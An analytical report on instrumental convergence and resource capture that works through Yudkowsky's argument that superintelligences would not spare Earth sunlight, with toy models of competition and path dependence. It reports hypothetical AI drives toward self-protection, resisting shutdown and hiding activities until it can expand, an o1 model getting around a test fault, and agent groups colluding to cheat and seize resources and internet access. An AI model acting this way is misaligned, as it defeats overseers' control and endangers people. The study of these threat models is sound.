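# Optimisation pressure and instrumental convergence: how resources can be used up without anyone deciding to take them all

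## Optimisers, instrumental goals and outcomes nobody chose

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims tend to want some of the same means, above all continued existence and resources. Computer scientists and philosophers developed it to reason about artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose aims nobody could know in advance. Optimisation pressure is the repeated favouring of whatever scores better on some measure, whether by a training process, buyers, rivals or an agent's own search. Together, the two ideas support the forecast that if many powerful AI systems come to exist and none of them cares about people, they will end up holding or consuming nearly every usable resource. This report calls that state resource capture. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute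 (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such systems would not leave Earth even its minute share of the Sun's output.

A resource can run out even though no single system decided to exhaust it. Explaining how this happens requires a few terms.

### Optimisers

An optimiser is a system or process that reliably pushes outcomes towards a narrow set of targets, whether or not it has a mind. The essay *The ground of optimization* offers a test for recognising one, which is whether the system reaches the same small set of end states from many different starting states, even when it is disturbed along the way. A short program for finding the square root of two passes this test. It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it a little in the direction that reduces the error. Changing the guess to 3 halfway through affects only how long the program takes to reach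 the answer. A growing tree also passes, because it still reaches full height after some of its branches are cut off, although it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A set of moving billiard balls fails, because nudging one ball changes where they come to rest.

This definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, though only as a weak optimiser. Adding a robot that carries the ball over barriers makes the combined system a stronger optimiser, because fewer kinds of obstacle can stop it. Yudkowsky had earlier measured optimisation by how unlikely it is that an outcome ranking so high in some agent's preferences would arise by itself. That measure presupposes an agent with preferences. The broader definition suits the present question better, because a market or a breeding population can push the world steadily in one direction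 without having preferences.

### Goals and the means they share

Some optimisers are agents, which choose actions for what those actions will bring about. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares illustrate this with drivers in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that substantially exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Drivers head for many different destinations, but almost all of them sometimes stop for fuel, so an observer can predict the stops without knowing where the drivers are going. Someone driving two streets to the shop is an exception, because the trip is too short to need a stop.

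The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro popularised the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that persist unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the deliberately tame example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play while switched off, so it has reason to resist being switched off. More space, time, matter and energy would help it play, so it has reason to take them, and its goal includes no concern for whom it hurts.

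The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent goal among people in modern societies, but one would hardly say that they have a drive to do it. He also limited his case for unlimited resource-gathering to a lone superintelligence without serious rivals, so it may not hold in a world of many AI systems. Agents that cannot expand easily, or whose equals have already claimed the available resources, may find that acquiring more is not worthwhile. Bostrom conceded that nobody yet understood these strategic complications well.

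The best source for the exact claim is Yudkowsky's account in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. He divides all the strategies open to an agent into two groups, X and everything else, where X might be "gather more resources". A utility function, U, gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The agent's best strategy, π, is the one with the highest expected value of U. X is convergent if π falls inside X for most choices of U.

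Yudkowsky defines "most" by imagining every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language and keeping those that could be used as utility functions with a realistic amount of computing. A claim is true of "most" utility functions if it holds for at least 90 per cent of these programs. He calls that figure arbitrary, and whether a claim meets it is a matter of judgement, since nobody ran the count. Researchers studying power-seeking later tried to replace this judgement with theorems.

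A strategy counts as convergent only if no alternative serves most goals better, so being useful is not enough. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. "Acquire resources" meets this standard more easily than "mine ore with pickaxes" because it is more general. An agent can pursue resources without wanting them for their own sake, just as airline passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere.

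An agent will gather all the resources it can if, for every plan it could follow, there is a slightly better one that uses one more joule of energy. Yudkowsky thinks most goals meet this condition, though he allows for exceptions. An agent with a small, bounded task and a built-in penalty for side effects would take only what the task required. He thinks engineers would have to work to build such an agent, and that where they failed, the agent would by default take all it could.

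All this describes a space of possible designs, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that it is not a forecast. What is true of nine in ten short programs may not be true of nine in ten of the systems that companies will build and keep running. Something has to connect the two groups, and the possible connections differ a good deal in what they require of the agents involved.

### Three routes to the same outcome

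In the most familiar scenario, a single agent has a goal that more resources always help it achieve, works out that taking everything within reach would help most, and does so. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a superintelligence of this sort, which is indifferent to people rather than malicious. It hides its activities until it controls its own factories, prevents anyone from building a rival, and then expands. For this to happen, the agent must have goals, a great deal of foresight, and enough of a lead that nobody can stop it.

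A resource can also be used up piecemeal, by many agents who each take a little more for local reasons. Suppose a farmer drills a deeper well to water this summer's crop. Her neighbours' wells run dry, so they drill deeper too, and after some years the aquifer is empty. Each farmer had a goal, but none planned beyond the next few harvests, and nobody had to foresee the total. Foresight might not have helped much, because a farmer who stops pumping saves little water if the others continue.

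Selection can work without goals or foresight. It changes what is common because some variants last longer or spread further than others. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, as an economist who knew where the petrol was could have predicted. If the petrol were on another road, the traffic pattern would change even though no traveller had changed course. Alchian's travellers have no plan, unlike the drivers in Yudkowsky and Soares's illustration, who stop for fuel because they have a journey in mind.

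Alchian was writing about firms, which survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever mix of reasoning and luck produced the result. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not as well as an ideal one. Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* describes biological evolution in much the same way. Evolution consists only of genes that replicate more often becoming more common, so it cannot look ahead. In the human retina, for example, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. Any engineer would fix this, but evolution has not, because no single mutation could reverse the whole arrangement, and an eye with a half-reversed retina would be blind.

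Selection favours whatever the competition rewards, which may not be the fullest use of resources. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists spreading between the stars. He assumed that they vary in their values, act independently and cannot enforce claims to places they have not reached. Given enough time, the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed occupy the frontier, whatever the others prefer. But the model also allows for large quiet regions behind the frontier where resources go unused, because the stragglers are hurrying to catch up and do not stay to extract them slowly. Selection leads to resource capture only if taking more is what keeps a system running or gets more copies of it made.

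The routes can also reinforce one another. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles, and Omohundro pointed out that rivals have an incentive to find and exploit such inconsistencies. Competition would therefore push agents to pursue goals consistently, as the argument from convergence assumes they do. Bostrom was less convinced, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever exploiter loses little by staying inconsistent. So how far competition turns inconsistent systems into planners depends on how strong the competition is. From here on, we deal mainly with piecemeal growth and selection, and discuss the single planner where it supports them.

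### Chimpanzees and people

Humans have already done something like this to another species. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that chimpanzees are losing ground because they live where there is land and wood that humans want, not because people who hate them are defeating people who love them. Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*, put the surviving population at fewer than 460,000, down from between one and two million. Industrial plantations and subsistence farms have spread into chimpanzee habitat, and mines, logging and new roads add to the pressure. Meanwhile, governments, a United Nations treaty body and many local groups have been trying to save the chimpanzees, although national protected areas cover only 17 per cent of the western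 subspecies' range.

Nobody planned this. People had a separate reason for each farm and each road, so this is mostly a case of piecemeal growth, though selection may have played a part earlier. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the spread of agriculture as an example of competition taking the world in a direction that hardly anyone would have chosen. Farming produced more food from a given area than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers, so it is hard to believe that people took up farming for its comforts. Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. If it is right, the practice of turning land into fields spread partly because farmers displaced foragers.

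The chimpanzee case is more complicated than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Poachers and pet traders take the animals themselves, and disease also kills them. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* reports that the western subspecies fell in number by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, while its range shrank by only 20 per cent over 24 years. Much of the loss must therefore have happened in places where chimpanzees still live, so lost territory cannot be the whole explanation.

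Villagers at Dindefelo in Senegal long tolerated chimpanzees eating their mangoes and baobab fruit, but human tolerance has limits. *Savanna chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) crop feeding at Dindefelo, Senegal* reports that in 2023 a witness saw someone harass a chimpanzee in a mango orchard, and that four days later there was a dead chimpanzee in the same place. The study lists the conversion of habitat into fields among the causes of the crop-feeding, so the hostility looks more like a result of habitat loss than its cause.

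Humans spread over more and more land without every human wanting more. In MIRI's essay on the Sun, Yudkowsky writes that plenty of people were content with a peasant hut and barely enough to eat, but the species still expanded because others kept going. His argument about superintelligences likewise requires only one that keeps going, even if most of them could be easygoing.

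## Yudkowsky's sunlight argument, premise by premise

Effective accelerationists, a loose movement of people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often said that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky's argument began as a reply to them on Twitter and appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 23 September 2024 as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The tweet he quoted had rejected the idea that anyone could make superintelligences care about people, so it relied entirely on the size of the solar system.

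People still make similar claims. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asked why a superintelligence at odds with humanity would stay on a planet as small as Earth, when the solar system is full of asteroids and moons and the Sun gives out so much energy. He complained that people leap from far greater intelligence to extermination as though every step between them were obvious. That complaint is fair, and Yudkowsky's essay supplies some of the missing steps, including that a superintelligence could move away from Earth and still block Earth's sunlight.

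### Earth's share of the Sun

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled as far as Earth, a distance d, it has spread over an imaginary sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth has a radius R and catches a disc of this light with an area of πR². Its share of the total is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

Earth's radius, R, is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 billion metres, so R ÷ 2d is about 0.0000213. Squaring that gives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky got his figure, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, from o1, then OpenAI's latest model, and used the radius and distance to check that it was roughly the right size.

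Yudkowsky supposes that a superintelligence would build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light. The collectors would use the light and give off waste heat, so a planet outside the shell would receive infrared radiation instead of daylight, and plants can't grow on that. To keep Earth alive, the superintelligence would have to leave a hole in the shell and give up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion, is $77.18. Arnault could easily spare that amount, but it doesn't follow that he will give it to any particular stranger who asks.

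Leaving the hole might well mean giving up more sunlight than this. Daylight comes from the whole face of the Sun, which is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth, so a hole the size of Earth would let through only a small fraction of it. In a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a hole big enough to leave the whole face visible would take up about one part in 70,000 of the surface. The same share of Arnault's wealth is over $2 million. A second layer of collectors farther out could catch most of the surplus light and reduce the loss. Either way, the loss is tiny but greater than zero, which is all the argument needs.

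The size of the Sun also gives less protection than it seems to. Earth could suffer before a superintelligence captured all the sunlight. If it built collectors closer to the Sun than Earth is, and they covered half of a sphere around the Sun, Earth would lose about half its sunlight unless something steered them out of the way. Steady growth also uses up large quantities quickly. A system that already used as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun would need to double its use only 31 times to need the Sun's entire output.

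### The four premises

Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. More energy is always of some use to the system.
2. Sparing Earth costs the system something.
3. A system that is indifferent to Earth and everyone on it will not pay that cost.
4. At least one such system does not stop before it reaches Earth's share.

Yudkowsky assumes that superintelligences exist and don't care about people. He argues for both claims elsewhere, and someone who rejects either can accept the four premises and still expect Earth to be fine.

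In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the first premise could apply to software, which has no obvious use for land or metal. Humans evolved on the surface and have no particular urge to visit the rock a hundred metres down, yet they dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. Software similarly depends on physical machines, which need power, so a superintelligence would plausibly want some energy. It would want the whole Sun only if it also met Yudkowsky's condition that one more joule always helps. He suggests that training will give an AI a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals, and that at least one of them will probably be open-ended in this way.

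The second premise is the calculation of how little sunlight would be given up by leaving a hole for Earth. The third, which Yudkowsky thinks his readers get wrong, is that whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends far more on whether he wants it than on his having $170 billion. He could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that to spend $77 on.

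A superintelligence that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system makes almost no difference, whether or not the superintelligence cares about people. He also argues that people could not trade for their sunlight, because the superintelligence could probably make better use of it.

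### Why expect one that keeps going?

The fourth premise is that some superintelligence "goes hard" enough to take all the sunlight, rather than every one of them using a few gigawatts and then stopping. Going hard means persisting, checking for mistakes and finding new approaches until the problem is solved. Yudkowsky calls this premise an "implicit lemma", an unstated step that the rest of the argument depends on. Of all the premises, it has the least support from arithmetic.

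Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody. Yudkowsky writes that OpenAI would call that a failure and build another AI. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on. AI companies have already done something like OpenAI's part of this on a small scale. Some AI models acted a bit lazy, and the companies retrained them to push harder, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

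This is a good reason to expect companies to keep going until they have AI systems that do a great deal of work, but a weaker reason to expect those systems to take a great deal for themselves. A drug company wants an AI that works hard on its drugs and has no use for one that covers the Sun in collectors for its own purposes. Yudkowsky therefore has to connect working hard with taking resources, and he does so through the way companies train their models.

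OpenAI trained o1 by having it reason through difficult questions step by step and reinforcing the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. o1 learnt to notice its errors, back up and try another approach, and in one security test it got around a fault that should have made the task impossible. Yudkowsky regards these habits as the components of going hard. To illustrate the difference they make, he contrasts an organisation that constantly checks its own work with one where everybody works their eight hours, assumes it went well and goes home. Training on harder problems should strengthen these habits, and AI companies are promising to solve very hard ones, including curing cancer and ageing.

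Yudkowsky considers whether a company could instead train a model to work hard on straightforward problems and never do anything strange. He allows that the training might hold as long as the problems resembled those the model had practised on, but he doubts that it would survive once the model was clever enough to reflect on what its makers had done to it. He also doesn't think that companies racing to sell a smarter product will produce such a model by default. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the habits of doing useful work and persevering are difficult to separate, and become more so as tasks get harder. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI can learn to be relentless about its user's task without becoming relentless about whatever else would help.

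Yudkowsky's chess example is meant to show that being relentless doesn't require ambition or any feelings at all. The chess program Stockfish looks through possible continuations of the game and picks the move that leads to the best position it can find. It is very hard to win a pawn from Stockfish, although it will give one up to set a trap. Nobody had to give it a desire to keep its pawns, because losing one usually makes the position worse, and the search avoids worse positions. A programmer could make a version that lets its opponent have a pawn or two once it is sure of winning, but Yudkowsky says this version would be no simpler to build. The ordinary search tries to keep every advantage, so the programmer would have to add code for the exception.

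This seems right about Stockfish, but less clearly so about optimisers in general. AlphaGo, the Go program with which Google DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose its moves by its estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was comfortably ahead, it gave away points that a human player would have kept. Nobody had to program it to be generous, because extra points stopped mattering once the game was almost certainly won. Whether a superintelligence would behave more like Stockfish or AlphaGo therefore depends on whether more energy would at some point stop helping it achieve its goals, which we can't learn from a board game.

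Stockfish also searches only over chess moves, so it doesn't try to take over a second computer to search faster. The example shows that a program can be tenacious without wanting anything in a human sense, but not that a tenacious program will seek resources. A program would do that only if it planned actions in the world, where it could make use of things like computers and electricity. AI companies are building such programs, so this difference weakens the analogy more than the argument.

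Yudkowsky's last example is the human species, which kept expanding although many people were content with little. Not everyone will stop to pick up $20 in the street, but if a quirk of the market leaves a billion dollars free for the taking, somebody will try to take it. Plenty of people never wondered why the stars burn, but others eventually found out and produced fusion on Earth. Yudkowsky also gives individuals some of the credit. Albert Einstein and Nikola Tesla chose which problems to work on and worked hard to solve them.

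So the human example contains two different patterns. Some exceptionally driven people did things that contented people would never have done, which closely fits the fourth premise, about a few who don't stop. But much of the spread over new land came from ordinary people who each wanted a farm. This is closer to the example of the farmers and their wells, where growth is piecemeal and nobody needs to be exceptional.

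Behind the simple argument, Yudkowsky has a more technical one, that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that isn't lazy. He asks readers not to rely on it too much. He thinks any objection that defeats the technical argument should also defeat the simple one, and that a critic should be able to explain how in plain language.

### One is enough, if it is free to expand

The fourth premise is that at least one system keeps going, so refuting it would require showing that none of them does. A clever friend who has no wish to rule the world is therefore not a counterexample, just as a thousand people who retire after making their first million don't disprove the existence of Elon Musk. Yudkowsky also doubts that the friend is a good example, because nobody has ever offered this friend the world, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

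That becomes hard to show when there are many systems. If there were 50 superintelligences and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of going hard, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. With ten of them it would be about 40 per cent. The calculation is weakest in assuming independence. If all 50 came out of the same training method, and the method fixed how easygoing they were, the chance would stay at 5 per cent however many copies there were. This is why it matters whether companies would really replace an AI that does little. Each replacement is a new attempt, perhaps with a new method, and the attempts continue until one produces something that sells.

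The premises also have to be true of the same system. Suppose that only one superintelligence keeps expanding, and it values Earth's forests. It will leave the hole that lets sunlight reach Earth, and the others' indifference won't matter unless one of them can displace it. "At least one doesn't stop" is therefore shorthand for the claim that at least one system always gains from more energy, cares nothing for Earth and can take Earth's share.

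One superintelligence that never stops will take all the sunlight only if nobody is both able and willing to prevent it. This last condition is easy to miss. Musk doesn't own everyone's house, and he couldn't take them all if he tried, because laws, courts and other owners would stop him. One person who never stops is enough to produce a very large fortune, but not to use up a country. This is why Bostrom limited his case to a superintelligence without serious rivals.

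Still, easygoing superintelligences can't be relied on to hold back the others. If each uses only its few gigawatts and doesn't interfere with the rest, none of them will stop one that takes more. To stop it, they would have to watch for it, agree on a response and keep enough power in reserve to carry it out, which would make them much less easygoing. At first they might not even have grounds to object, since nearly all the Sun's light goes into empty space and belongs to nobody. A collector takes nothing from anyone until it blocks light that someone was using.

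### What nobody chooses

The idea that no single decision aims at the final result is clearest where Yudkowsky writes about history. In MIRI's copy of the essay, he writes, "We collectively went hard," and goes on to describe a larger process that behaved as if it were going hard itself. He applies the same idea to companies when he says that Meta would carry on if OpenAI stopped, and when he concludes that AI development won't naturally lead to a varied set of superintelligences that are all easygoing. On this account, an AI could end up taking the Sun without any executive wanting it to, because each executive only has to want a better product than the last one or a competitor's.

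In these passages, nobody chooses for a relentless system to exist, but the system does decide to take all the sunlight, even if harming Earth is no part of its purpose. In the final step, Yudkowsky describes a single superintelligence that can either absorb all the Sun's energy or leave a gap so that some sunlight reaches Earth. It absorbs everything because leaving the gap would give it slightly less energy for its other purposes.

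In a stronger version of the argument, many systems use up the sunlight piecemeal, as the farmers use up the water in their aquifer, and none of them ever wanted all of it. This version is a reconstruction that fits what Yudkowsky writes about humanity, since no peasant who cleared a field was trying to cover the planet with fields, but he doesn't make the claim about superintelligences. While a single superintelligence would need a goal that more energy always serves, many systems could use up the sunlight with modest goals if something kept pushing each of them to take more. Yudkowsky's essay contains no model of how competition would do that.

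### How he has put it since

In 2025 Yudkowsky mostly argued from the goals of a single AI. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the questions his book with Soares answers include why an AI wouldn't leave people alone in such a big universe. In their online replies to similar hopes, they repeatedly argue that humans are almost never the most efficient way to do anything and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. A reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes one of the book's premises as the claim that a superintelligence would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which Yudkowsky wrote with five colleagues, likewise argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.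 If that is true of every superintelligence, the argument doesn't depend on whether at least one in a crowd will keep going.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) describes groups of AI agents that worked together that summer to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. These groups are closer to the crowd of superintelligences in Yudkowsky's argument than the 2024 essay's example of a single model in a security test, although the agents were far from superintelligent.

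The idea that somebody else will always carry on has become more prominent in Yudkowsky's writing, but he now applies it mainly to people. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, he writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and find someone else. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. He argues that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, since Nvidia sells every chip it can make. He also says that if the researcher about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

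He admits that each of these events would cause some delay, but he thinks they could achieve nothing more, because shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people. He may underestimate the delay. Researchers who change jobs don't bring their old employer's data centres with them, and if only two or three companies can build the most advanced systems, losing one could delay progress by more than a few months. The claim is most convincing for individual researchers and weakest for the largest companies, which are few and expensive to replace.

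The essay also extends the logic of "one is enough" from AI systems to countries. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, Yudkowsky writes, a superintelligence built there could kill people everywhere else, so a ban has to hold in every country. In 2024 he had mentioned a treaty as the only answer he could see to companies replacing one another. In 2026 he argues that such a treaty is possible, citing the effort to limit nuclear weapons as a precedent. In the 1940s and 1950s some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building nuclear weapons, but proliferation was much slower than the pessimists expected. So he does not think the result is inevitable, even though he thinks that no single person or company can prevent it by stopping.

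## Competition and path dependence: how sensible steps add up to resource capture

Three small models can supply the competitive mechanism missing from MIRI's essay on the Sun. None is Yudkowsky's. Because they use invented round numbers, they can show what follows from an assumption but not whether the assumption is true of AI.

### One operator that keeps doubling

Suppose a resource comes in 10,000 units and 100 operators hold one unit each. An operator could be a company, an AI system or a group of AI systems that acts as one. Ninety-nine of them are content with what they have, and the other doubles its holding every year. It will have taken everything the rest don't hold when it has 10,000 − 99 = 9,901 units, which takes

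log₂ 9,901 ≈ 13.3 years.

By then 99 per cent of the resource belongs to the one operator in a hundred that isn't easygoing. None of the operators has changed its attitude or lost the unit it began with. A survey of those attitudes would have been almost useless for predicting this outcome.

If all 100 operators doubled every year, the resource would run out in 6.6 years. If 99 of them were content to stop growing, it would last only twice as long. Slower growth would also just delay this, since at 10 per cent a year the one growing operator would use up the resource in about 97 years.

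The other operators have the best chance of restraining the growing one early on, when they have the least reason to try because most of the resource is unclaimed. After 6.6 years, the growing operator holds as much as the other 99 combined, but 98 per cent of the resource is still free. After 12.3 years, half is free, but the growing operator is almost 50 times as big as all the others combined and will take the rest in about a year.

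No real operator keeps doubling its use of a resource every year until none is left. The best sites usually go first, and the remaining ones take longer to build on. If growth slowed towards the end, the process would take longer than 13 years, but the same operator would still take the rest. If further growth stopped being worthwhile, some of the resource would stay unused.

The model also assumes that the growing operator never stops wanting more. If it instead has a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming content for good, the chance that it is still growing after 13 years is only about one in four. Now suppose that it grows by splitting into separate copies, each with its own 10 per cent chance of becoming content each year. Copies that become content stop splitting and the others carry on, so the growing part multiplies by 1.8 a year on average instead of 2. The copies typically take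 up the whole resource in about 15 years, and the chance that they all become content before then is only about 1 per cent. This is a reason to worry more about a desire for growth that software can copy than about the same desire in one ambitious person.

### Ten operators who would all rather stop

The doubling model needs an operator that differs from the rest, but a commons (a resource that several parties share and nobody controls) can be overused even if everyone is alike and nobody is greedy.

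Suppose ten operators draw on the same resource. An extra unit is worth 3 to the operator who takes it but leaves all ten operators, including the taker, worse off by 1, perhaps because a water table falls for everyone. The taker gains a net 3 − 1 = 2, while the group loses a net 10 − 3 = 7.

If k of the others take a unit, an operator that also takes one ends up with 3 − (k + 1) = 2 − k, while one that holds back ends up with −k. Taking is better by 2 whatever the others do, so all ten take, and each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. They would all prefer to have left the resource alone, but any operator that had been the only one to hold back would have ended up with −9.

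As with the farmers and their wells, foresight doesn't solve this problem. Foresight would help if a single owner bore all the costs, since the owner would see that an extra unit brings in 3 and costs 10. A charge of more than 2 per unit would also stop the taking, if somebody could collect it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that enforced such limits themselves.

The commons model explains overuse better than it explains complete capture. If the remaining units become so hard to extract that one is worth less than 1 to its taker, everyone stops taking them. But selection can make the problem worse before then. Alchian's firms survived by doing better than their actual competitors, so an operator with a return of −7 can outlast one with a return of −9. If the operators with the lowest returns go out of business, the ones that hold back will go first.

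This version of the commons is optimistic in assuming that the operators suffer from the overuse, which gives them all a reason to negotiate. If the harm from each unit fell on people outside the group instead, the ten operators could reach a perfect agreement and still take everything. A group of AI systems that cooperated well but didn't care about people would be in that position.

### Small events that decide large outcomes

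A process is path-dependent if its end state depends on the order of its early steps. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrated this with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random, and an event as small as a dog running into the road could decide which side gets ahead. Once one side is far enough ahead, joining the majority is much safer, and soon everyone drives on that side.

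Economists call this increasing returns, meaning an option becomes more worthwhile as more people choose it. Arthur noted that the winning option needn't be the better one. It also becomes hard to dislodge, which is known as lock-in. For example, a small payment won't persuade individual drivers to switch sides of the road and face oncoming traffic.

Arthur then built a model in which people choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Someone who prefers B gets a payoff of a + s·n(A) from technology A and b + s·n(B) from technology B. Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, s is the value that each of them adds, and b is larger than a. This person will give up B for A once

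n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) ÷ s.

If the preference for B is worth 5 and each earlier adopter adds 1, A needs a lead of more than five to win over people who prefer B. Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, depending on which option that person prefers. Once A passes the threshold, everyone who arrives chooses it, so its lead can only grow. With a different order of arrivals, B could have shut out A instead.

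Many resources instead become more expensive as more people use them. Arthur's example was hydroelectric power, whose price rises as the good dam sites run out. Popularity then makes an option less attractive, so small accidents cancel out and two competing technologies each keep a predictable share. Lock-in is therefore more likely in something like AI software, which developers can improve as they learn from its users, than in the land and energy it needs. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the version published in the *Economic Journal*, adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, as people choose whichever technology they think others will choose.

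The mathematician George Pólya's urn makes the role of luck easier to calculate. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Drawing red makes red more likely next time. The chance that the first ten draws are all red is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11,

whereas ten heads in a row from a fair coin has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

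The first draw moves red's share of the urn from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the thousandth can't move it by more than a tenth of a percentage point. So red's share settles down on any one run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between almost none and almost all. If the first draw is red, red has a three in four chance of ending up in the majority.

The number of balls does not depend on luck. After n draws, the urn always contains n + 2. If each ball is a unit of some resource and the urn has room for 10,000, it will be full after 9,998 draws on every run.

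### What depends on the path and what doesn't

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that history is full of accidents and still predict where it will end, because they are predicting the number of balls in the urn, not their colours. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that an outcome is predictable when almost every path leads to it, even if nobody can predict the path. They expect the same ending whether AI advances through a breakthrough in long-term memory, stalls for a decade until someone finds a better algorithm, or improves gradually, with people patching each problem as it appears, until one day the AIs become able to cut humanity out.

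On this view, the path affects who ends up holding the resource, but not whether it all gets taken. Who holds it could matter a great deal to people on Earth if one of the possible holders cared about them. Yudkowsky thinks it will matter little, because he expects nearly all the possible holders to be indifferent.

Early steps can also determine whether anyone is able to show restraint later. Suppose the red operators would agree to leave part of the resource unused, but could enforce this only if they ended up with at least two-thirds of it. Before the first draw, their chance of reaching that share is one in three. If the first ball happens to be red, the chance rises to five in nine, which is five times the one in nine they would have if it were blue.

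If the red operators did enforce a limit, however, the urn would never fill. It fills on every run only because the rules add a ball at every draw. The urn therefore fills regardless of the path only if nobody gains both the power and the will to stop it. Yudkowsky's position is conditional in the same way. He thinks that some paths from the present avoid resource capture, because a treaty could prevent superintelligence, but that nearly every path leads to it once indifferent superintelligences exist and nobody can restrain them.

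That is still a strong claim, and more stories wouldn't do much to establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a hundred stories might be more convincing than one, but a hundred stories by the same two people would probably share their assumptions. They do say that their case has to rest on the general arguments in their book, and that the story is only an illustration.

The three models assume different things about the operators and their surroundings:

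| Condition | Doubling operator | Commons | Urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | At least one operator keeps growing | Not needed, since identical operators all take | At least two colours, or there is no mix to decide |
| Persistence of traits | The growing operator or its copies keep growing for about 13 doublings | Not needed, as long as taking pays at each choice | Each new ball has the colour of the one drawn, and no ball leaves |
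| Rival use | A unit that one operator holds is unavailable to the others | Each unit taken makes the others worse off | Each ball uses up room that another colour could have had |
| No enforcement | Nobody caps the growing operator | Nobody charges enough to make taking unprofitable | Nobody removes balls or stops the drawing |

### How much selection does it take?

Yudkowsky himself has warned against assuming that competition always produces evolution. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, responded to a claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He asked how much pressure there would be. To answer this, he used an equation by the population geneticist George Price:

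change in the average characteristic = covariance (relative fitness, characteristic).

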